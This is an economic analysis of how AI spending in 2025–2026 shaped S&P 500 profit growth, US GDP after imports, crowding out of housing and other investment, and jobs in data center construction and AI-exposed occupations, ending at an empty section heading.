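Some of the fastest growth had little to do with AI. The war between the United States and Iran raised oil prices, and Exxon Mobil and Chevron were reportedly among the ten largest contributors to third-quarter growth. Goldman expected profits to rise 109% in the energy sector and 64% in information technology. Together, the two sectors would supply about 80% of the index's growth. Analysts expected almost no growth at companies that sell nonessential consumer goods, and a decline at those that sell staples such as food.

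The energy sector held back S&P 500 profit growth in the first quarter of 2026. Profits were growing 28.6%, or 30.0% without energy, according to Dhillon's *This Week in Earnings 26Q1* (2026). By the second quarter, Exxon Mobil and Chevron were among the largest contributors to profit growth. If profit growth at the other 493 companies rose between those quarters, the increase would therefore partly reflect the price of crude oil.

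Boeing joined the top contributors because it had taken a $4.9 billion charge a year earlier for delays to its 777X airliner, and analysts now expected a much smaller loss. The absence of that charge would add about 0.8 percentage points to the index's profit growth before tax, even if Boeing sold no more aircraft than the year before. EchoStar, a satellite company, ranked among FactSet's top five contributors for a similar reason. Analysts expected Meta's profit to grow more than 500%, also largely because of charges the year before, according to MarketWatch.

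A company that goes from a large loss to a small one has no meaningful growth rate, but it still adds to the group's total profit growth. Lists of top contributors therefore mix companies with fast-growing sales and companies recovering from a bad year.

Tariff refunds are another possible cause. The US Treasury returned about $69 billion of tariffs to companies in the third quarter, which Goldman put at about 6% of the pre-tax profits of all American businesses. The size of the effect on third-quarter profit growth is unclear because some companies had already counted refunds as income in the first half of the year, and many importers that received refunds are not in the S&P 500.

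### Growth at ordinary companies

Goldman estimates that ten companies will supply 68% of third-quarter profit growth, up from 47% in the first quarter and 48% in the second. Micron, Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet and Broadcom account for 52 percentage points of that, and Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Marathon Petroleum, Boeing and one other company for the remaining 16.

Growth elsewhere was still substantial, including the roughly 10% that analysts expected outside the top ten. The chief market strategist at MAI Capital Management, whom 정 quotes, compared the index to a team whose stars lead while the other players also contribute. In mid-October, ten of the index's eleven sectors were reporting growth or on course to do so, according to Nordqvist.

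Growth of 10% is impressive for a group that excludes the ten largest contributors, because excluding them lowers the growth rate in any quarter, even one in which almost every company does well. According to Butters, analysts in the autumn of 2025 had forecast growth of only 5% to 15% over the next four quarters for the other 493 companies, including that group's largest contributors. But a company outside the top ten could have had a good quarter without any help from AI.

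Median growth gives a similar picture. It is the growth rate of the company in the middle when all 500 or so are ranked by growth. Every company counts equally, whatever its size, and Micron's profit growth of more than 1,000% affects the median no more than growth of 20% would. Goldman expected the median company's earnings per share to grow 9%, down from 14% growth in the second quarter.

At first sight, this slowdown looks like strong evidence that the gains from AI spending weren't reaching other firms. Analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow 116% year over year in the third quarter, up from 87% in the second, while the typical company's profit growth slowed. Since the quarter began, they had also trimmed their profit margin forecasts for the median company and cut them for every sector except information technology.

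But the 9% growth figure for the median company was a forecast made before most companies had reported, and about 84% of companies went on to beat expectations. If the median company beat its forecast by 3.5%, as the index did overall, its profit grew about 13%, which would erase most of the slowdown. Profits outside the Seven were also well above the October estimates, and the large share of companies that beat forecasts suggests that the extra profit didn't all come from a few very large ones. The typical large company probably did better than the October previews implied, though far below the 34.7% growth of the other 493 as a group.

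### Choosing a measure

Each measure tracks something different, so they can give very different impressions of the same quarter. The figures below are forecasts from October, except those in the first row.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | Other 493: 34.7%; Magnificent Seven: 27.0% | Did seven particular companies grow faster than the rest combined? |
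| Index without two companies | 20%, against 29% with Micron and Nvidia | How much does total growth depend on those two? |
| Top-ten share | 68% of growth | How concentrated were the extra profits? |
| Growth outside the top ten | About 10% | Did profits still grow without the biggest winners? |
| Median company | 9% | How fast did a typical large company grow? |
| Grouping by theme | AI infrastructure 54% of growth, hyperscalers 19% | How much growth came from companies that build or supply AI? |

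The fixed groups are popular because their membership never changes, which makes quarters easy to compare. Analysts already expect profits at the other 493 companies to grow faster again in the fourth quarter, by 30.8% against 24.1%, according to 樊. The thematic grouping is a better guide to whether AI's gains are spreading, because it at least puts Micron and Nvidia together. Goldman's preview implies that companies outside the AI theme, including the oil companies and Boeing, would contribute about 7 percentage points of the index's 27% growth.

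The median is the better guide to how widely companies share in the growth, but it doesn't show why profits grew. A bank that earns more because interest rates rose raises the median just as much as a bank that saves money with AI. It would be more useful to compare median growth at companies that use AI heavily and don't supply data centers with median growth at similar companies that use it little. For 2025, Yu and colleagues counted only about 35 deep or production-stage adopters outside the technology sector, so a few unusual results could change the outcome of that comparison.

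## How much of the spending raises domestic output, and what it crowds out

American companies import most of the computing hardware in their data centers, so AI spending adds much less to US gross domestic product (GDP) than the total spent. The buildout can also lower other firms' output if it takes workers, chips or credit they would have used.

### What an imported server adds to GDP

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

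GDP = consumer spending + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other components include purchases of foreign goods. Suppose a hyperscaler pays an American dealer $100 for a server that the dealer imported for $90. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $90, so GDP rises by $10, the value of the dealer's own work. The subtraction removes the $90 of foreign production counted in investment, so it doesn't imply that the import reduces domestic output.

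The example changes if a US company designed the server's processors and keeps $40 of the $90. The company earned that money through work in the United States, so the accounts should include a $40 export, and GDP should rise by $50. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may miss some of this income and so understate what AI investment adds to US output.

A server can also affect imports and GDP in different quarters. If it arrives in September and the dealer delivers it in October, imports and inventories both rise by $90 in the third quarter, so GDP doesn't change. In the fourth quarter, investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $90, so GDP rises by $10.

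A 90% import share is realistic for the hardware. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, the Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) calculate that imports of high-tech equipment equal about 90% of US business investment in it. This ratio may overstate the true import share because households buy some of the imported machines. For a whole data center, TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* puts the imported share of the cost at roughly 75%. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. If 90% of that equipment were imported, it would make up about 61% of the campus's cost, and any imported transformers or cooling systems would raise the import share further.

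### The Federal Reserve staff method

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists choose broader categories that include AI spending. Soto and colleagues combine investment in software, data center buildings, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. They add net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which usually lower the total because the US imports far more of these goods than it exports.

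Each category's contribution to growth is approximately:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth during the quarter

Multiplying by four turns quarterly growth into an annual rate, so a category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows 10% in a quarter contributes 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The full formula adds a correction because official growth rates compound over the year. When GDP is growing at about 2%, the correction for a category of this size is less than a thousandth of a point.

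Some imported computers are laptops for households, which are not AI investment. To allow for this, the economists multiply the trade figures by a weight:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

The weight is capital goods' share of imports other than food and vehicles. If that share is 60%, the method subtracts $60 of every $100 of imported computers. But the weight is based on all capital goods, including aircraft and turbines. Data centers probably account for a larger share than this of the recent increase in computer imports, so the method may subtract too little and overstate AI's contribution.

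By this method, the AI categories contributed 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% that quarter, according to Axios, so they accounted for about a third of growth. The result varies considerably between quarters because imports arrive unevenly.

Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are imperfect. Including power facilities and software overstates AI investment, because these categories also cover electrical infrastructure for ordinary factories and programs that have nothing to do with AI. Leaving out communication equipment understates it, because that category includes data center networking as well as mobile phones and broadcasting gear.

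### Why estimates range from zero to 92%

The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Most other estimates fall between these two. They include several by James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, who compares alternative definitions in Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

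| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Subtracts imports? | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | No | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Yes | About 28% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
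| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers and power facilities | Yes, in part | About 35% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information processing equipment, software and data centers | No | 50% |
| Knightley, core | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | No | 44% |
| Knightley, core net of trade | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | 36% |

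Imports explain most of the disagreement about early 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues use nearly the same categories as Furman but subtract technology imports, which lowers the first-quarter contribution to growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution in the second quarter was 0.6 points, and the two quarters together equal about 28% of growth over the half-year. For the first nine months of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues put the share at around 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%.

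Much of the remaining gap between Carpinelli and colleagues and Hatzius may come from software. Private fixed investment is a little under a fifth of GDP. In the second quarter of 2025, software added 3.3 percentage points to the growth of that investment, and therefore about 0.6 points to GDP growth. That equals the entire net contribution from technology in Carpinelli and colleagues' paper, so hardware added almost nothing once imports were subtracted. The first quarter gives a similar result. Hatzius's explanation, as TechRadar reports it, is about equipment, most of which is imported, and he still considers AI's effect slightly positive. Counting only hardware can therefore give "basically zero" from the same data that give 28% when software is included.

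Knightley's categories make less difference. Excluding equipment such as photocopiers and medical instruments lowers the share from 50% to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it only to 36%. The effect of imports is small partly because Knightley first adjusts their value for inflation, using producer prices for electronic components. Those prices had surged, so the volume of imports rose less than their dollar value. If prices for imported servers rose more slowly than these component prices, the calculation subtracts too little.

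In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Patro and Rubinton (2026) use a wider set of categories that includes research and development. They conclude that AI-related investment contributed significantly to growth in the first nine months of 2025. Including research tends to raise the estimated contribution because research is mostly done domestically, but it also counts spending by laboratories that do no work on AI.

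The period matters because AI investment's share of growth can change even when the investment doesn't. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), so a contribution of 0.3 points would have been 150% of growth. Revisions can also change the share. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and later raised it to 2.2%. A contribution of 0.7 points would have fallen from 47% of growth to 32%. Contributions in percentage points are easier to compare across quarters.

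The later estimates by Soto and colleagues and by Knightley use different methods, but both suggest that AI and related technology accounted for roughly a third of US growth in early to mid-2026, after subtracting imports. That probably overstates AI's direct contribution somewhat, since both estimates include ordinary software.

### What data centers produce

Beyond the investment in building it, a data center can also add to GDP through the computing services it sells once it opens. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumer spending, and a foreign company's use of an American data center counts as an export. If an AI company trains a model on rented servers and records the cost as research and development, the national accounts treat that cost as investment. An insurer's AI subscription, however, is an input to the insurer's own product, so it adds to GDP only if the insurer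 uses it to produce more, or something more valuable.

Carpinelli and colleagues also measure technology's contribution by adding up what US industries produce, which avoids having to subtract imported servers. Computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet services, and computer systems design together added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. That was about 40% of growth over the half-year, but much of these industries' output is unrelated to AI.

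The paper suggests that AI services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as investment in the centers does. This depends on the one-year payback that Carpinelli and colleagues calculate from list prices, and on a large share of the services going to final users. So far, household spending provides little evidence of such a large contribution. According to Knightley, bank data suggest that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Across about 130 million households, that is roughly $1 billion a year. A large contribution would therefore have to come mainly from exports, government or AI companies' own research. Exports of computer services, which include much more than AI, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier.

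Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treat AI as a single sector and estimate its 2025 output at about $250 billion, less than 1% of US GDP. They find that, adjusted for quality, this output was growing about 2,600% a year because data centers were expanding and hardware and algorithms were improving. This rate measures growth in the amount of AI work the sector could do, and people's incomes did not rise nearly as fast.

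### The third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from BEA's first estimate of 3.4% (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. Business investment grew 16.1%, with equipment up 21.8% and intellectual property, which includes software and research, up 13.6% (牛, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, 2026).

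These figures allow a rough estimate of the gross effect. Business investment makes up about 14% of GDP, so it contributed a little over 2 percentage points to growth. Equipment and software, which include trucks and office programs as well as AI servers, accounted for about 1.6 of those points.

Imports subtracted about 2.6 percentage points from GDP growth, by 牛's figures, and the total drag from trade was 3.21 points because exports also fell. The fall in exports had little to do with AI. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) points to farm products, vehicles and spending by foreign tourists. Baker attributes most of the rise in imports to computer chips and related products. If these goods made up 60% of the rise, they would cancel almost the whole gain from equipment and software.

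That calculation could be too pessimistic because some of the imported chips may still have been in warehouses. Inventories added 1.6 percentage points to growth in BEA's first estimate (Lichtenberg, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, 2026). BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists wholesalers and manufacturers as the largest contributors to that increase. If half of the additional inventory was AI hardware, the net contribution would be about 0.8 points instead of zero. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton similarly described the net contribution, based on the first estimate, as "more modest" than the investment figures.

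AI spending adds to GDP growth only while it keeps increasing. If companies spend the same amount on new data centers each year, GDP stays higher but doesn't grow faster. Goldman's economists wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom", according to Lichtenberg. But capital spending by the four largest spenders is on course to rise by about $310 billion in 2026, and analysts' consensus forecast of $1.04 trillion for 2027 implies a similar increase. If prices and import content stayed the same, the contribution to GDP growth would shrink only gradually.

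### Which countries gain from the imports

The main foreign beneficiaries are Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. Mexico assembles servers. US server imports almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and Carpinelli and colleagues find that they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

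Trade data record the country that shipped a server, so they overstate what the assembling country earns. A server from Mexico may contain processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that together cost far more than the assembly. In the earlier example, most of the $90 might go to companies outside Mexico, including the American designer.

Fiori and colleagues looked for such gains in earlier technology booms. They used US data from 1993 to 2019 to identify periods when better and cheaper equipment encouraged investment, and estimated how other countries' output responded. Taiwan and South Korea gained more than their total trade with the US would suggest, and Mexico gained about as much as they did. Canada, which trades heavily with the US but supplies less of this technology, gained less. The results support the idea that spending on American data centers raises output in supplier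 countries, but they don't measure the current boom.

### The case for crowding out

The estimates of AI's contribution to GDP don't show what Americans would have bought or built without the AI spending. If a contractor builds a data center instead of a hospital, data center investment rises but total output may not. Economists call it crowding out when one kind of spending reduces other spending by raising interest rates or using up scarce inputs.

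Baker argues that AI is already crowding out other investment, probably less through interest rates than through competition for construction workers and computer chips. Baker notes that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Knightley also writes that technology appears to have "cannibalised" other business investment, which was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026.

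Conditions allow AI spending to crowd out other production, because an economy with few layoffs and high inflation has less room to build more of one thing without building less of another. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 197,000 a week in late October, the lowest since 1969, according to Lichtenberg. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October.

Imports reduce the pressure on domestic resources, though. A $100 server with $90 of foreign content uses only $10 of American labor and materials, apart from the design work. High import content therefore limits both how much AI spending adds to GDP and how much labor and material it diverts from other American producers. Building the data center and its power supply requires local labor, so crowding out is more likely there.

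Timing is a problem for Baker's argument. If AI spending were the main reason for the decline in other business investment, that investment should have weakened further as AI spending grew. Instead, by Knightley's figures, the year-over-year declines ended in the first quarter of 2026, while AI spending was accelerating. Investment in industrial equipment rose at an annual rate of 24.7% in the third quarter, but this is not clear evidence of a wider recovery because the category includes turbines and transformers, some of which go to data centers.

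### Borrowing costs

The interest rate on 10-year US government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker says most observers think AI spending caused the bulk of the increase. A furniture maker that borrows $10 million at a rate 1 percentage point higher pays an extra $100,000 a year in interest.

Baker is skeptical that AI caused most of it. Investors may instead be expecting the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. The Fed had reasons to do so apart from AI, including higher energy prices from the war with Iran. US military spending, which the government needs to pay for, was also growing at an annual rate of 11.7%.

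These explanations overlap. If AI investment adds to demand when the economy has little spare capacity, the Fed may raise rates to hold down inflation, and investors will expect it to. AI would then be one cause of the higher rates even if Baker is right about what investors expect. The wider gap that Jefferies saw between corporate and government borrowing rates is more specific evidence, because expectations about the Fed don't directly explain it. But that gap could also widen if lenders charge data center owners more for fear that they won't repay, without raising rates for firms in other industries.

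### Construction workers and memory chips

Baker cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers in parts of the country. Data centers are one plausible cause, but Baker also mentions the deportation of many workers. Weak homebuilding should have freed some workers for other projects, but it does less to relieve a shortage of industrial electricians, because a carpenter who frames houses can't readily do their work. Wages and employment by trade, which the next section covers, are better evidence than reports of shortages.

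The evidence for memory and other chips is much stronger. Baker reports that computer equipment prices, which had fallen for decades before the AI boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Fiori and colleagues find the same reversal in import prices for computers and semiconductors, which make up about 16% of US goods imports. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, as an increasingly important constraint.

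Few dispute that AI demand is a major cause of higher memory prices, because memory makers can't build factories quickly. The fall in Micron's shipments to its client business is consistent with AI orders taking supply away from personal computers. Higher prices benefit Micron and, to a larger extent, its Korean competitors, so much of the transfer from buyers to memory makers leaves the United States.

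Higher chip prices also make AI investment look larger than it is. If a company pays 13% more for the same servers, its capex rises but its computing capacity doesn't. Real GDP excludes price increases, so only additional or better equipment counts as growth.

### Electricity

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A new data center buys another 2 billion, slightly more than a 200-megawatt campus uses when it runs nonstop. If all customers pay the same rate, the charge falls to 9.2 cents if the new power lines and plants cost $100 million a year, and rises to 10.8 cents if they cost $300 million.

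Knightley finds that power generation and data centers are the only sectors in which US construction spending is growing. Soto and colleagues note that some of the new power equipment will serve homes and factories, so data centers are not responsible for all of it. The rise in construction also does not show who will pay, which depends on the contracts that utilities sign and the rates that regulators approve. Fuel prices affect electricity bills too, so a higher national average is weak evidence that data centers are raising them. Comparing utilities that have many data center customers with similar utilities that have few would be more informative.

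### Housing and other building

Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, according to BEA's first estimate, and has fallen in six of the past seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centers "squeezed out home building" but cites no evidence for the link. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the decline to high mortgage rates.

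Homebuilders' main problem seems to be a lack of buyers. A survey measure of buyer traffic fell in early October to its lowest level in almost 15 years, according to Lichtenberg, and Baker reports that vacancy rates rose in the third quarter. If data centers were mainly taking workers away from homebuilders, there should be more frustrated buyers and fewer empty homes. AI is more likely to have hurt housing by raising mortgage rates, though its effect on rates is disputed.

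Mortgage rates can't explain the whole decline either. They rose by more than a percentage point in a year, but most of the increase came in September and October 2026, after most of the fall in housing investment. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that the 30-year rate of 7.32% in October was below its 50-year average of 7.68%. Knightley adds that house prices surged after the pandemic, which makes any given mortgage rate harder to afford.

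The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research in the US, and construction in that sector has fallen back since the program ended. That drop counts as a decline in construction outside data centers, but AI did not cause it. Other commercial construction is roughly flat, according to Knightley. Competition from data centers may be holding it back, but a flat total doesn't show how much companies would have built without that competition.

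The fall in housing investment had a small effect on GDP compared with the AI buildout. Housing investment is a little under 4% of US output, so its decline at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter subtracted only about 0.1 percentage points from growth. The loss from crowding out could be larger if housing investment would otherwise have grown. If it had grown at a 5% annual rate, for example, it would have added about 0.2 points, making the total loss about 0.3 points.

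## Jobs and pay in building data centers and in using AI

AI spending affects employment in two largely separate ways. Building data centers creates jobs for electricians, engineers and factory workers, but most of these jobs end when construction does. Companies that use AI may need fewer programmers or claims handlers, or sometimes more, and this effect could last much longer.

### Jobs in the buildout

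Building a data center takes far more people than running one. When Meta announced its Louisiana project in December 2024, it expected to need about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and to create about 500 permanent jobs. It then planned to spend $10 billion, or about $20 million per permanent job.

Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.6 billion is for the building and power infrastructure. If site labor makes up 30% of that $2.6 billion, construction workers receive $780 million in pay and benefits, less than a tenth of the campus's total cost. Assuming each worker costs $120,000 a year, this pays for 6,500 years of work, or about 2,200 people for three years.

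National figures show growth in most of the industries that build, equip or power data centers. The table compares October 2026 with a year earlier, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential specialty trades, such as electrical work | 2,948,600 | +101,100 (3.6%) |
| Nonresidential building | 952,600 | +34,300 (3.7%) |
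| Heavy and civil engineering construction | 1,212,700 | +29,200 (2.5%) |
| Electrical equipment and appliance manufacturing | 448,400 | +18,600 (4.3%) |
| Utilities | 611,500 | +9,600 (1.6%) |
| Semiconductor and electronic component manufacturing | 376,800 | +7,300 (2.0%) |
| Computer manufacturing | 99,700 | +1,500 (1.5%) |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 454,800 | −25,900 (−5.4%) |

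The seven growing industries added about 202,000 jobs. That is almost a quarter of the country's net job growth over the year, but only 0.13% of all payroll jobs. The figure includes some jobs unrelated to AI, such as building hospitals or roads. It also leaves out workers who moved to a data center from another site in the same industry, because those moves don't change the industry's total.

The last row of the table covers companies that run data centers and many that process data for other businesses. Employment at these companies fell by 5% during the largest data center boom on record. New data centers evidently hire too few permanent staff to make up for job losses elsewhere in the industry.

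Construction lost 9,000 jobs in the first eight months of 2025, then added 52,000 in the next three. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, attributed the growth largely to nonresidential specialty trades, and particularly to demand for data center electricians, according to IronPros' *Construction Employment Rose by 28,000 Jobs in November*.

Hourly wages in construction also rose, by 4.3% in the year to September 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Average hourly earnings across the private sector rose 3.1% in the year to October, while consumer prices rose 3.8%. Construction workers therefore gained about half a percent in purchasing power, and the average private-sector worker lost a little. Electricians on data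 center sites may have done much better than the construction average, which also includes homebuilding, where specialty contractors cut 35,800 jobs over the year.

The gains are also uneven across the country. Only half of US metropolitan areas added construction jobs over a 12-month period, according to *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026). The report attributes the growth to data centers, power projects and factories. Houston added the most jobs, while Atlanta lost the most even though it is a major data center market.

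### Why multipliers overstate the gain

Forecasts of a data center's effect on employment usually add up direct, indirect and induced jobs. Direct jobs are on the project itself. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as the plant that mixes the concrete. Induced jobs come from workers' spending, for example at restaurants near the site. The multiplier is total jobs divided by direct jobs. Louisiana expected Meta's 500 permanent jobs to bring more than 1,000 indirect ones, which implies a multiplier of about 3.

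Suppose a project employs 1,000 construction workers for a year and supports 500 jobs at suppliers and 700 through the workers' spending. The multiplier is 2.2 and the forecast is 2,200 jobs. But if 600 of the construction workers would otherwise have worked on a warehouse, the project adds only 400 direct jobs. The warehouse would also have supported jobs at suppliers and through its workers' spending. If it had the same multiplier, the true gain is 880 jobs, 60% less than the forecast.

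Most multipliers come from input-output models, which record how much each industry buys from the others. The simplest versions assume that employers can always find more workers at the current wage. That assumption is reasonable in a deep recession but poor when construction unemployment is 3.5%, as it was in September 2026.

The number of workers a data center takes from other projects depends on why those projects are struggling. Only 12% of contractors have data center work under contract. Obando (2026) reports in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* that Basu blamed an October decline in the industry's backlog of work on worsening prospects among the other 88%. If high interest rates caused the decline, some of the people data centers employ would otherwise be idle, and the multiplier is more accurate. If contractors are losing projects because they can't find electricians,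 the multiplier is much too high.

The vacancy data fit both explanations. Phillips (2026) reports in *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* that openings, hires, quits and layoffs in construction were all higher in October than a year earlier. The rise in quits suggests that workers are leaving for better offers, while the rise in layoffs suggests that some contractors have run out of work. In Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026), Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, also said that other projects were "being held back".

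Adding up the local forecasts for every project would also overstate the national gain, because the forecasts leave out losses elsewhere. If an electrician moves from Texas to a site in Louisiana, the total would include Louisiana's gain but not Texas's loss.

### How using AI changes employment

AI can reduce a company's need for workers by doing some of their tasks, which economists call displacement. It can also make the company's product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the company needs more workers. And it can create new tasks for workers, such as checking the AI's work.

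If AI lets each of an insurer's 100 claims handlers process 25% more claims, the insurer needs only 80 of them for the same work. If lower prices then attract 10% more customers, it needs 88. If it also hires five people to check the AI's decisions, it employs 93. Without any new tasks, its business would have to grow by 25% for it to keep all 100 handlers. Such growth is much more likely for a small insurer taking customers from its rivals than for the whole industry, because people need only so many policies.

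Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller found that AI lowers demand for the tasks it can do, but that companies moved workers to other tasks and grew faster, which made up for much of the loss. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside an older study by Acemoglu and others, which found that workplaces more exposed to AI hired fewer people for jobs outside AI.

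### Young workers and programmers

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development, with occupations in which it can do few. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Among software developers of that age, employment in July 2025 was almost 20% below its peak in late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline in employment.

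Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms instead of occupations. They treated a firm as an AI adopter once it began recruiting people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment then declined at adopters relative to other firms. Both studies trace the decline mainly to slower hiring, so it largely affects people looking for a first job. But a company that recruits AI specialists may be reorganizing its staff for other reasons too, so the difference between firms may not be due to AI alone.

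Higher interest rates are one rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates quickly in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies depend heavily on investors who will wait years for profits. Comparing workers within the same firm removes this effect only if higher rates reduce hiring equally across the firm's jobs. For example, a company that cancels a new product may stop recruiting junior programmers but keep its junior salespeople.

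Technology companies also hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. They could have reduced their staff afterward by not replacing junior employees who left or were promoted, which would produce the same pattern as AI. The stable employment of older programmers is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because firms often protect experienced staff when they cut back.

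The timing of the fall in young developers' employment suggests that AI was not the only cause. The fall began in late 2022 and 2023, when chatbots could write short pieces of code but could rarely finish a programmer's assignment. AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks by running code and using other software, are more likely to replace workers, but they came into wide use only in 2025.

### The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market

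Borri and colleagues looked for the effects of these agents. Few companies disclose how much they use them, so the economists inferred each firm's exposure from its share price.

The economists started with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. They counted a response's tokens as agentic if the response ended with the model calling a software tool, such as to search a database or edit a file. Agentic tokens grew from 8.5% of OpenRouter's total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

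They then estimated this relationship for each firm over 26 weeks:

firm's return = constant + agentic beta × growth in agentic tokens + market beta × market return + unexplained part

Returns are weekly and exclude what an investor could have earned without risk. A firm has a high agentic beta if, in weeks when agent use grows quickly, its shares tend to do better than the market's movement would predict. Health companies had the most negative average agentic beta. Their shares returned about 0.47% less in weeks when agentic token growth was one standard deviation higher.

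The betas do contain some information about AI. A firm whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its regulatory filings over the next six months, compared with a 5.5% chance for the average firm.

Borri and colleagues measured demand for labor using 34.8 million online job postings by 1,784 listed companies. Companies with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine, compared with firms in the same industry of similar size, growth and finances. A similar measure of exposure to AI use in general predicted almost nothing after they accounted for the agentic beta.

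If a firm expects trouble, its share price may move and it may cut hiring, even if agents play no part. To avoid attributing such cuts to agents, the economists studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's coding agent, on September 29, 2025. They measured each firm's beta just before the release, held it fixed, and tracked the firm's job postings afterwards.

| Postings after the release | Change per standard deviation of agentic beta |
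|---|---|
| All jobs, six months | −4.7% |
| All jobs, nine months | −4.3% |
| Same occupation at different firms, six months | −3.3% |
| Senior jobs, six months* | −0.4%, not significant |
| Other jobs, six months* | −4.5% |
| Jobs that expect the use of AI tools, six months* | −0.2%, not significant |
| Jobs that don't, six months* | −5.2% |

\* After controlling for exposure to AI in general.

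The smaller estimate, 4.2%, controls for general AI exposure. For the average company, which posted 334 jobs a month, it amounts to about 82 fewer postings over six months. Firms with high and low betas did not differ significantly before the release. Nine months later, postings had risen about 7% on average in the quarter of firms with the lowest betas and fallen about 1% in the quarter with the highest.

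Postings that asked for no more than a year of experience fell about as much as those that asked for two years or more. Only postings that required at least six years of experience did not fall. This differs from the Stanford result, in which the youngest workers lost most, and suggests that agents may affect people well into their careers.

Advertised pay didn't fall at the exposed firms. But the economists compared the average salary in each firm's postings, and senior jobs made up a larger share of those postings after the release. That shift would raise the average even if pay for each job stayed the same, so it could hide a small decline in pay for a given job.

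### What the agents study cannot establish

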